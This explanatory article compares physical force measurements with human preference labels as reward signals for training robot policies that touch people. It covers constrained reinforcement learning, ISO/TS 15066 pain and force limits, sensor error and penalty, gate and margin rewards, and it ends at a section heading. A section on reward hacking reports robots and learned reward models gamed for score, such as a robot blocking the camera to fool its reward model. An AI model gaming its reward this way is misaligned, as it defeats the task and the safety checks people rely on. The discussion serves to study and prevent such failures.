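# Reward Design for Safe Robot Policies: Physical Measurements Compared with Human Preference Labels

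## What are the two kinds of reward signal, and why does the choice matter for safety?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot attempts a task many times, usually in simulation first, and a program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the robot's controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Reward design means deciding what earns the score. It affects the safety of people near the robot because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if it is harmful. The score can come from a physical quantity that a sensor or simulator reports, such as force, speed or distance, or from people who compare recordings of the robot and say which behaviour was better.

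In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick a small screw out of a person's open palm, then tested it with twelve volunteers. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand, so the arm needs a limit on how hard it may touch rather than a ban on contact. The researchers used a force sensor at the arm's wrist and set the limit at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag resting on the palm.

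Suppose the arm makes two attempts. In run A the gripper presses with a peak force of 8 newtons, takes the screw and leaves. In run B the peak force is only 4 newtons, but the gripper drags the thread of the screw across the skin and needs three tries to close on it. Peak force is a physical metric, meaning a quantity that a fixed rule computes from sensor readings or simulator state. Both runs are far below the limit, and B scores better on this metric. The person who held out the hand may well record "run A was better than run B". This record is a preference label, which has no unit and doesn't include a reason or how much better A was.

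Both records can be accurate. Mulkana and colleagues concede that comfort also depends on impulse, contact duration and contact area, none of which peak force captures. For the reverse task, in which a robot passes a water bottle to a person, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, thought it unclear which measurable quantities make a handover fluid. So they had people rate a handover from 1 to 10, or say whether it was better than the previous one. When the person was stationary, the well-liked handovers showed limited force and little jerk (sudden change in acceleration). People also liked handovers that took about half a second, and disliked it when the robot held on to the bottle for one or two seconds. The study used a single object and few people, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the labels evidently reflected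 timing as well as force.

### Policy, trajectory, reward and cost

Training adjusts the robot's controller, called the policy. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In the palm task, the policy takes in nine numbers (the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity) and outputs three, the next small movement along each axis. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of states and actions from all or part of a run. The reward is the number that training tries to maximise over a trajectory. Most algorithms assign a reward at each step and add these up, and they maximise the average total because runs vary.

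A cost is a separate number that counts safety violations, and the designer wants it below a threshold. If the designer instead subtracts violations from the reward, the arm may score higher by committing them. Suppose a lifted screw earns 100 points and every newton above 50 loses one point. If pressing at 80 newtons instead of 50 raises the chance of a good grasp from 60 to 95 per cent, the harder press gains 35 points on average and loses 30, so training will favour it. A heavier penalty would stop this, but the designer has to guess how heavy, and if it is too heavy, the best-scoring arm may be one that never comes near the hand.

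### A limit with an adjustable price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer write down the limit instead of the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces, and $d$ is the limit. Published versions often give later steps less weight. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, uses this form. Its reward covers the music, and a separate cost covers problems such as contact between the hands and excessive joint motion.

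A common way to solve the problem turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size training sets for itself. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and the easiest way to think of it is as a price, in reward points, on each unit of cost. After each round of training the algorithm compares the cost with the limit and moves the price. The textbook rule, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

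$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Let the cost be 1 for any run that exceeds 50 newtons and 0 otherwise, let $d$ be 0.01, and let $\eta$ be 10. While 5 per cent of runs break the limit, the price climbs by 0.4 each round. Once only half a per cent do, it drifts down by 0.05 a round, and it never falls below zero. The designer chooses "at most one run in a hundred", which is something one can argue about with a safety engineer, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that produces it.

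The penalty rises only when the policy breaks the limit, so the method relies on violations during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that this basic scheme does not guarantee strict compliance until training has converged. Violations are tolerable in a simulator, but much less so when the robot is working on a volunteer's hand.

The formula also limits the average total cost per run, but a single moment may cause an injury. Suppose the cost is the force itself, summed over sensor readings. A run that rests on the palm at 5 newtons for 100 readings costs 500, while a run with one blow of 200 newtons and no other contact costs 200 and so looks safer. Counting runs above 50 newtons fixes this, but then 51 newtons costs the same as 500, and the limit may still allow either in one run out of a hundred. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement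 Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the largest cost along a trajectory. This limit suits the palm best, but it is harder to train against than the standard one. The paper proves that, with a limit on the peak, the price method may fail to find the best policy that respects the limit, even in a problem with only two states.

### Where a judgement comes from, and what training does with it

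None of this mathematics requires the cost to be a measurement. Discussions of reward design often conflate who or what supplies a judgement with how the developers use it. A judgement can be a term in the reward, a constraint, a check while the robot runs, or a test after training, and either a measurement or a person can supply it for any of these uses.

People cannot watch millions of attempts, so their labels usually train a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements and then supplies the reward in their place. The usual recipe for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two trajectories' scores into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. In the palm task the possibilities look like this:

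| Use | Measured force | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term | Subtract points for each newton over the limit | Add the score from a reward model |
| Constraint | Keep runs above 50 N under one in a hundred | Keep a cost learned from comparisons below a threshold |
| Run-time check | Slow the arm when its motion could exceed the limit | A supervisor watches and takes over the controls |
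| Test after training | Log peak force over several hundred pick-ups | Volunteers compare two finished policies |

The less familiar combinations exist in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost from human preferences and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, so human labels fill a role one would expect a sensor to fill. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) use measurements instead of human judgments to compare pairs of trajectories, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. For a simulated walking robot, the preferred trajectory is the one that passes more tests of torso angle, height and speed. Other systems use separate methods for performance and safety. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use preference learning to make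 a handover more effective and rely for safety on impedance control, which makes the arm yield when something pushes it.

A fair experiment comparing physical measurements with human labels has to use both in the same way, either as rewards or as constraints. If one team trains a robot with measured force as a constraint and another uses human labels as a reward, and the first robot turns out gentler, the result may owe more to the constraint than to the force sensor.

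How much harm an error does also depends on how the score is used. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, that mistakes tend to average out when a score only sorts existing recordings. Errors in a reward are more serious because training searches for behaviour that scores well, and one rare region where the score is wrong can be enough to make the reward fail. They put run-time checks in the same class, since a mistake there can damage hardware. In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) recommends rewards based on independently verifiable quantities, such as peak force, but holds that a safety penalty in the reward cannot replace separate limit enforcement, collision detection or an emergency stop. These separate protections also include safety filters, which are components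 outside the policy that check each command and change unsafe ones.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the designer wanted. It can happen because the reward is only a stand-in for the designer's aim, and training pushes the policy toward higher reward even where the two differ.

A robot can exploit either kind of signal, scoring well without doing its task. An arm that hovers above the palm without touching it gets a perfect score for contact force but doesn't deliver the screw. Learned judgements can also be fooled. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a newer case, in which a vision-language model (a network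 that takes in images and text) judged whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The predicted reward rose throughout training as the model kept accepting unfinished work as finished, but the robot never succeeded.

Skalse and colleagues also define the idea precisely: a stand-in is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A stand-in that rewards only a clean attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the latter. If the stand-in rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so a reward can be safe even though it leaves out the kitchen. The general result is more restrictive. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two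 reward functions can avoid every reversal only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically.

They acknowledge that this standard is strict, since it depends on whether a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, not on whether training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which a policy counts as reward hacking when training on the stand-in leaves it with a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. For the palm, the base policy might be a slow approach that an engineer programmed by hand.

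### Availability against credibility

Why not use the most trustworthy judge for everything? Mostly because that judge is expensive. Wan and colleagues use the word verifier for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, and they compare verifiers on two properties. Availability covers how much a verdict costs, how early in a run it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much a high score tells about the task. They sort verifiers into four families by who supplies the judgement:

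- Human verifiers are people who compare, score or interrupt runs. They stand closest to what the task is for, but their verdicts are costly and sometimes inconsistent.
- Rule-based and formal verifiers apply a criterion that someone wrote beforehand, such as "peak force below 50 newtons". They are cheap to repeat once the sensor data exist, and credible as far as the rule and the data represent the task.
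- Learned and pretrained verifiers are neural networks, reward models included. They can score every moment of every run, and their accuracy depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data.
- Model-intrinsic verifiers read signals that the robot's own policy or predictive model already computes, for instance its uncertainty about the next action. These cost almost nothing and have only an indirect connection to success.

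The survey finds that, across the families, credibility falls as availability rises. This pattern comes from a classification rather than from measurements, and the force sensor does not quite fit it. A wrist sensor is cheap and fast, and its force readings are quite credible. They lose credibility only when somebody takes a low reading as evidence that the whole pick-up went well.

Human verifiers supply preference labels by judging which of two runs is better. A reward model trained on those labels then scores the next million attempts, and it makes the errors of a learned verifier. In most training runs, therefore, the comparison is between a written rule and a network's imitation of human judgement, so evidence that people judge well does not show that the network does.

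A judgement about the task isn't automatically a judgement about safety, either. According to Wan and colleagues, benchmarks that check a safety property separately from success consistently show that policies which complete more tasks are not safer. If the judges of the palm task are asked only "which run was better?", they may be answering mainly about the screw.

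## Where do physical safety limits come from, and how well can they be measured?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published force limits for robots that touch people in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that work next to people without a fence. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists the specification's four modes of operation. In three of them, the robot stops when someone comes close, keeps a distance that depends on its speed, or moves only while a person guides it by hand. The fourth, power and force limiting, allows contact and caps how hard the robot may press on each part of the body.

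ISO (2025) has since moved most of these requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations. The limits are now in an annex that ISO labels "informative", meaning that they are guidance and not requirements. The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can verify only a complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the program. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a knife. The standard applies to workplaces with adult workers and excludes households, healthcare and any place open to the public.

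### Impact and clamping

The limits depend on whether the body part can get away. In a free impact the robot hits a hand that recoils, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. In clamping, the hand is stuck between the robot and something solid, such as a table, and the force lasts as long as the robot pushes. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the dividing line as half a second: the back of the hand may take 280 newtons before that and 140 afterwards. These are some of the values in the DGUV guide, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted:

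| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | no value | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | no value | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

Impact limits are twice the clamping limits for both force and pressure. No impact limit is listed for the skull and face because the designer is supposed to keep the robot away from the head.

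A contact must stay within both a force limit and a pressure limit. The pressure limit is needed for edges and points. A push of 50 newtons, the threshold in the palm task, is far below the hand's force limit, but through a screw tip with an area of 0.1 cm² it produces 500 N/cm², almost twice the palm's clamping limit of 260 N/cm². The force limit is needed for broad padded surfaces, which put little pressure on the skin but can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

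Clamping deserves more attention than its lower numbers might suggest. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, reports that most real injuries, and especially the fatal ones, come from the pushing that follows the first impact.

### Who decided what hurts

The pressure limits come from people's reports of pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes the study behind them, in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe with steadily rising force against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that the volunteers pressed a button to signal their pain threshold, the point at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain.

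Pain thresholds varied a lot between people. On the index fingertip of the non-dominant hand, the median volunteer reported pain at 58 newtons, but one in ten reported it at 35 newtons or less, and one in ten did not report it until the force exceeded 102 newtons. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

The limit table uses the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, the value below which three quarters of them lay, so about three in four volunteers had already reported pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. For that same fingertip, the median threshold was 185 N/cm² and the limit is 270 N/cm². The 12,047 measurements left only 16 small bruises, but DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

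The force limits come instead from 180 published sources. DGUV's own institute reviewed them, aiming for values that cause no injury serious enough to reach level 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for impacts also comes from the literature, where the reported factors were usually above two. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has run its own volunteer tests, separates the values in ISO/TS 15066 that volunteer studies have verified from those based only on literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that newer tests with Fraunhofer IFF measured limits for impacts directly and that the standards committees now have the results.

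New measurements alone won't settle the limits, because the results depend on which threshold researchers ask about and on the contact conditions. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men at 29 places on the body. Average thresholds for the onset of pain ranged from about 24 to 107 newtons across the body, while those for the most pain the men could bear were roughly four times as high, from about 90 to 430 newtons. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, in which 37 people said when an impact hurt, found considerable differences between its results and those of earlier studies, and attributed them to different contact conditions.

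A "physical" limit already contains human judgement. A sensor can show that a robot pressed with 130 newtons, but people decided that 140 is acceptable. For pressure limits, volunteers judged when pain began, and a committee then decided which sensation should count and how many people's thresholds the limit may exceed. For force limits, people mostly judged how much injury is tolerable. Researchers collected these judgements once and turned them into fixed numbers, so a robot can check itself against them repeatedly without asking anyone again.

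This makes the limits more like preference labels than they first appear, but the Mainz volunteers had a much easier question to answer than people judging a robot video. They reported one sensation in their own bodies while an instrument recorded the force that caused it. They did not have to weigh pain against speed or guess what somebody else felt.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

Vorndamme and colleagues point out that the first phase of an impact is over too quickly for the controller to reduce the force, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough to stay within the force limit. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts each force limit into a speed limit, using a model of two masses and a spring.

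The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the hand has mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. Compressing the spring by a distance $x$ takes a force $F = kx$ and stores an energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. Substituting $x = F/k$ gives

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

With the permitted force in place of $F$, this is the most energy the tissue may take up. (Some safety filters limit this energy directly.)

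The next step is to find how much energy a collision supplies. The robot and the hand approach each other at relative speed $v$. The spring is shortest at the instant when both move at the same velocity. Momentum is conserved, so the energy of their common motion cannot go into the spring, and only the energy of their relative motion can:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}$$

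The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If a robot arm has 16 kilograms of moving parts and carries a one-kilogram load, the engineer can count half the moving mass plus the load under ISO/TS 15066, so $m_R$ is 9 kg. If the person's hand weighs 0.6 kg, the reduced mass is 0.56 kg. The DGUV guide gives a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for hands, which is 75,000 N/m, and the impact limit is 280 newtons. The permitted energy is then $280^2/150{,}000 \approx 0.52$ joules, about what a 100-gram apple gains by falling half a metre. The speed limit is therefore 1.36 metres per second, a normal walking pace.

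This result depends mostly on the hand's low mass. If the robot's effective mass doubles to 18 kg, the permitted speed falls only to 1.34 m/s. But if the hand lies flat on a table, it cannot recoil, so the reduced mass becomes the full 9 kg of the robot and the limit drops to 0.34 m/s. An engineer who treats this contact as clamping from the start, and so uses the force limit of 140 newtons, gets 0.17 m/s, an eighth of the speed permitted for the free hand.

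Engineers disagree about which case applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification of the same name, shows that the specification's inconsistent terms let people interpret the same contact in several ways and so reach different risk assessments.

The ISO/TS 15066 model is also rough. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) measured the impact force of two common robot arms driven downward onto a force-measuring device at many positions. The force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace, and one arm never clamped the device. The model's formulas sometimes gave values that were far too low and sometimes far too high. A likely cause is that they use a fixed value for the robot's mass, although an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction in which it strikes.

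### What stands between the contact and the reading

The same spring model shows how fast a sensor has to be. The free hand and the robot stay in contact for half an oscillation, $\pi\sqrt{\mu/k}$, or about 9 milliseconds, and the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. The DGUV guide calls for at least 1,000 readings a second in safety measurements. A robot that logs force 100 times a second takes one reading every 10 milliseconds and may miss the contact entirely. Filtering the signal removes noise, but heavy filtering also delays and flattens the peak, so the recorded maximum is too low.

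Readings from certified instruments also vary. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports a test in which a robot hit a certified measuring device 60 times at 0.4 m/s. The force averaged 98 newtons, plus or minus 44. The researchers attributed the variation to slightly off-centre hits and small differences in when the stop command took effect. They considered the robot safe because the average was below the 140-newton limit for clamping. But if the 44 is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded the limit. The device was also covered with a layer of foam. The researchers estimate that the average would have been 117 newtons without it, which on the same assumptions would put about a third of impacts above the limit. Some of the variation comes from the instrument, so the true share could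 be lower, but an average is a poor test of a limit that every contact is supposed to respect.

Where the sensor sits matters as much as its quality. A wrist sensor, like the one in the palm task, measures only the load that passes through the wrist:

- It misses the robot's elbow hitting someone in the ribs.
- It misses most of a pinch. When two gripper fingers squeeze a fold of skin, the forces on them are equal and opposite and cancel out before they reach the wrist.
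- It picks up forces that nobody feels. A one-kilogram gripper that brakes at 10 m/s² pulls on the sensor with 10 newtons.

Many robot arms have no force sensor and estimate contact force from motor current, which indicates the torque at each joint. Software subtracts the torque predicted from gravity, acceleration and friction, and attributes the remainder to contact. Gear friction changes with temperature, load and wear, so some of the remainder is error. If the torque estimate at one joint is wrong by 4 newton-metres, the force estimate is wrong by 5 newtons for a contact 80 centimetres from the joint and by 20 newtons for a contact at 20 centimetres. The force estimate is therefore least accurate close to the joint, where a person is hard to protect because the arm has little room to give way.

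Simulation has no sensor noise, but the contact force depends on settings that the developer chooses. Rearranging the speed formula gives a peak force of $v\sqrt{\mu k}$, which is 82 newtons for the free hand at 0.4 m/s. The same collision produces 164 newtons if the simulated surface is four times as stiff as real tissue, and 41 newtons if it is a quarter as stiff. Developers often set stiffness to keep the simulation stable and fast rather than to match skin. The friction setting has a similar effect on sideways forces. If it is too low, a gripper slides across the palm with hardly any drag.

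*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), describes a further difficulty. The equations of motion change abruptly as a robot goes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding, so a small error in the timing of contact can produce a large error in force. A policy that stays under 50 newtons in the simulator may therefore exceed that limit on a real hand, and the force needs to be measured on the real robot.

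### Legged and humanoid robots

The discussion so far assumes a robot that stays upright when its power fails. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, no ISO safety standard covered industrial robots that must actively balance. ISO approved work on one, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and planned to publish it in about May 2028. ISO now lists the document as a committee draft under review. It will cover robots in workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will cover how companies integrate them.

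Other rules may come sooner. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots in December 2026, and that the country expects to build more than 100,000 of them this year. The standard is one of nine mandatory humanoid standards in the ministry's plan, which allows 18 months for each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). The reported provisions cover consent and privacy, including a requirement that the user confirm before intimate physical contact, but set no limit on force.

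There is no agreed safety limit yet for a falling robot. Cutting the power is the standard emergency measure for a fixed arm, but it may make a balancing robot fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases about 530 joules, roughly a thousand times the energy permitted in the hand example. Much of that energy would go into the floor, but a person underneath could absorb a good part of it, quite possibly through the head, for which the existing table has no impact value.

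Children, frail people and patients lack agreed limits too, because the volunteers were healthy adults and ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the places where robots would meet anyone else. The table also has no entry for sliding contact, in which a surface presses and drags at once. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, on contact with moving machine parts in general, treats sliding as a separate category, but it covers the body only up to the shoulders. The screw thread that scraped across the palm at 4 newtons therefore meets the force limit, and there will be no agreed limit for the scrape itself until ISO sets one.

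## How is a physical limit turned into a training signal?

Once someone has set a limit, such as 50 newtons on a person's palm, the designer of the reward has to decide what a robot loses by exceeding it. Force isn't the only candidate. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues also list limits on how fast the force changes and on impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it lasts. A designer can build any of these limits into training in four ways:

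- A penalty subtracts points from the reward, usually in proportion to the measured quantity.
- A constraint leaves the reward alone and caps the average of a separate cost.
- A gate sets the whole score of a run to zero if the run breaks the limit.
- A margin scores a run by how far it stayed from the limit.

These methods treat the same behaviour very differently. Here are the scores for four runs of the palm task, with 500 points for taking the screw and a limit of 50 newtons:

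| | Takes the screw, peak 10 N | Takes the screw, peak 60 N | Misses the screw, peak 60 N | Never touches the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 540 | 490 | −10 | 0 |
| Constraint | 500, cost 0 | 500, cost 1 | 0, cost 1 | 0, cost 0 |
| Gate | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin (force only) | 40 | −10 | −10 | 50 |

### A penalty sets a price

The penalty row uses the formula from ContactRL, the system that Mulkana and colleagues trained for the palm task. Training took place in a simulator, where a flat plate weighing half a kilogram stood in for the hand and changed position from run to run. A run ended when the gripper grasped the object, or after 150 steps. The reward adds four terms, each with its own weight:

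$$R = w_r\,r_{\text{reach}} + w_s\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_j\,r_{\text{jerk}} + w_p\,r_{\text{proximity}}$$

- The reach term is 500 when the gripper reaches the object. At every other step it is minus the distance between the gripper and the hand.
- The safety term is zero without contact and $50 - F$ with contact, where $F$ is the force on the hand in newtons.
- The jerk term is meant to discourage sudden changes from one step to the next. (The printed formula gives it a plus sign, which would encourage them, but the text makes the intention clear.)
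- The proximity term rewards large steps far from the hand and gives less for them close to it.

The paper splits the safety term in two, with one expression for forces up to 50 newtons and another for forces above, but both simplify to $50 - F$. At a weight of 1, a 10-newton touch therefore receives 40 points and a 60-newton touch loses 10. Each extra newton lowers the reward by one point whether the force is 5 newtons or 500, so the penalty doesn't get steeper above the limit. Raising the threshold to 140 newtons would add 90 points to every contact.

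With the bonus of 500, the hard touch still earns 490 points, against 540 for the gentle one. The final version gives the safety term a weight of 2, so the totals become 480 and 580. The penalty lowers the reward as force increases but doesn't forbid any amount of force. Even with the higher weight, a robot that reaches the object ends with a positive total for any blow below 300 newtons, while the impact limit for hands in ISO's annex is 280 newtons.

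Like most reinforcement learning systems, ContactRL also discounts later rewards, in this case by 1 per cent per step. If we ignore the small per-step terms and use a weight of 1, a 10-newton touch that comes ten steps later is worth 488 points, so the robot does slightly better by grabbing at once with 60 newtons. At a weight of 2, the gentle touch scores higher until the delay reaches 19 steps. This trade-off between force and time results from the bonus, the weight and the discount together rather than from a direct choice, so a designer who adjusts one of them to speed up learning also changes how much force the robot will use to save time.

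Mulkana and colleagues tested five versions of the reward on 1,000 simulated runs each. With the reach term alone, 52 per cent of runs exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the force term at a weight of 1 cut this to 13 per cent without slowing the arm. Doubling the weight made the arm too cautious. The final version kept the doubled weight and added the jerk and proximity terms. Only 0.2 per cent of its runs exceeded the limit, and the median peak force was below 10 newtons. The proximity term doesn't involve force, but it probably helps because it encourages the arm to slow down before contact, whereas the force term has no effect until the gripper hits the hand.

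### A constraint caps the average

A constraint might work better than a penalty because the designer doesn't have to guess a weight. Mulkana and colleagues compared ContactRL with two constrained methods. SAC-Lagrangian uses the standard Lagrange multiplier method, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the constraint at every update.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
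|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Average time (s) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| Average force (N) | 9.9 | 6.1 | 14.8 |
| Violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 931 | 1,355 | 3,924 |

ContactRL completed far more pick-ups than SAC-Lagrangian and moved more smoothly, but the two tied on safety. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 87.7 per cent, and the text reports one violation in 1,000 runs, which is 0.1 per cent, not 0.2. The difference between these violation rates hardly matters, because one violation in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

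CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations. Its forces varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 newtons, and many light contacts kept the average low despite a few hard ones.

The comparison is weak evidence that penalties are better than constraints. The researchers picked ContactRL's weights from five candidates and describe no similar search for the other two methods. ContactRL's reward also contains terms for smooth motion and a careful approach, which could also have helped a constrained method.

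*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) points out that simulators usually report a collision cost only after the collision has begun. To get an earlier warning, the paper uses CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. In one run of a simulated racing task, CLIP's danger signal rose several steps before the collision.

One run is weak evidence, and in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found no evidence in a racing task that CLIP's signals anticipate collisions. The signals also had almost no effect on the multiplier. Adding them cut the rate of catastrophic runs from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in a separate driving benchmark, but probably not by giving advance warning. A cost on distance or speed gives warning more directly, since both change before contact.

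Tetteh and Fleming also note that a cost summed over a whole run can favour policies that make little progress. A car that barely moves seldom crashes, so a low cost means little without the success rate.

### A gate wipes out the score

A gate multiplies the task score by 1 if the run stayed within the limit and by 0 if it did not:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\max_t F_t \le 50\big]\cdot R_{\text{task}}$$

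Some scores for self-driving software use a gate, so that a collision cancels the credit for everything the car did well. In robot training, gates more often depend on task success. *SimpleVLN* (2026), which trains robots to follow written directions through a building, tested a reward that was zero for a failed run. For a successful run, the reward was the length of the reference route divided by the length of the route the robot took. Replacing this ratio with a flat reward of 1 raised success from 68.9 to 70.1 per cent on one benchmark and from 67.7 to 71.0 per cent on another, so grading successful runs for efficiency had slightly lowered the success rate.

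A safety gate stops a robot from making up for a violation by doing the rest of the run well, but a policy that often breaks the limit can still score more over many runs. Suppose a careful policy takes the screw in 60 per cent of runs and never exceeds the 50-newton limit, while a rough one takes it in 95 per cent of runs but exceeds the limit in 30 per cent. If violations are equally common in successful and failed runs, the rough policy scores points in 66.5 per cent of its runs, compared with 60 per cent for the careful one, so training favours the rough policy.

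A gate also doesn't lower the reward for a run that has already failed. A robot that can't find the screw gets zero reward whether it withdraws or keeps jabbing at the palm, so it has no incentive to fail safely.

### A margin measures the distance to the limit

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on measurements over time, such as "the force always stays at or below 50 newtons". *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) scores a requirement that a quantity stay at or below a limit by its margin, which is the limit minus the quantity at each moment. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that a positive margin means the robot meets the requirement, and a larger one means it is further from breaking it. Researchers call this margin robustness.

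For a requirement that must always hold, the score is the smallest margin in the run. For something that has to happen at least once, it is the largest. If two requirements must both hold, the smaller of their scores counts. Suppose the robot must never press harder than 50 newtons and must at some point come within 1 centimetre of the screw, and that it takes three readings:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
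|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 0 | 38 | 12 |
| Force margin (N) | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| Distance to the screw (cm) | 20 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Distance margin (cm) | −19 | −3 | 0.5 |

The run meets the force requirement by a margin of 12 newtons and the distance requirement by 0.5 centimetres. These margins cannot be compared directly because their units differ. If the designer divides each margin by its limit, the force scores 0.24 and the distance 0.5. The run's overall score is the smaller of the two, 0.24, so only applying less force would raise it. Choosing this scale is a judgement, much like choosing the weights of a penalty.

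ContactRL's safety term, $50 - F$, is a force margin. ContactRL adds this term to the others, so the bonus of 500 can easily outweigh a shortfall of 10. Temporal logic takes the minimum instead, so with a peak force of 60 newtons the score is at most −0.2, however good the grasp is.

Using the minimum also has a drawback, because only the worst moment counts. After one push of 60 newtons, the robot can press with 55 newtons for the rest of the run without lowering its score further. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dependence on the past for robots that keep replanning as they move. Its version of the score isolates what the remaining motion contributes, and it improved performance in simulation.

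Reinforcement learning also needs feedback before a run is over, when the final margin is still unknown. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore represents the margin as an interval instead of a single number. After the second reading in the example, the final force margin can be at most 12 newtons. Wan and colleagues describe TGPO, which breaks the requirement into subgoals and standing limits so that it can reward progress during the run.

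### Large policies that learn from success alone

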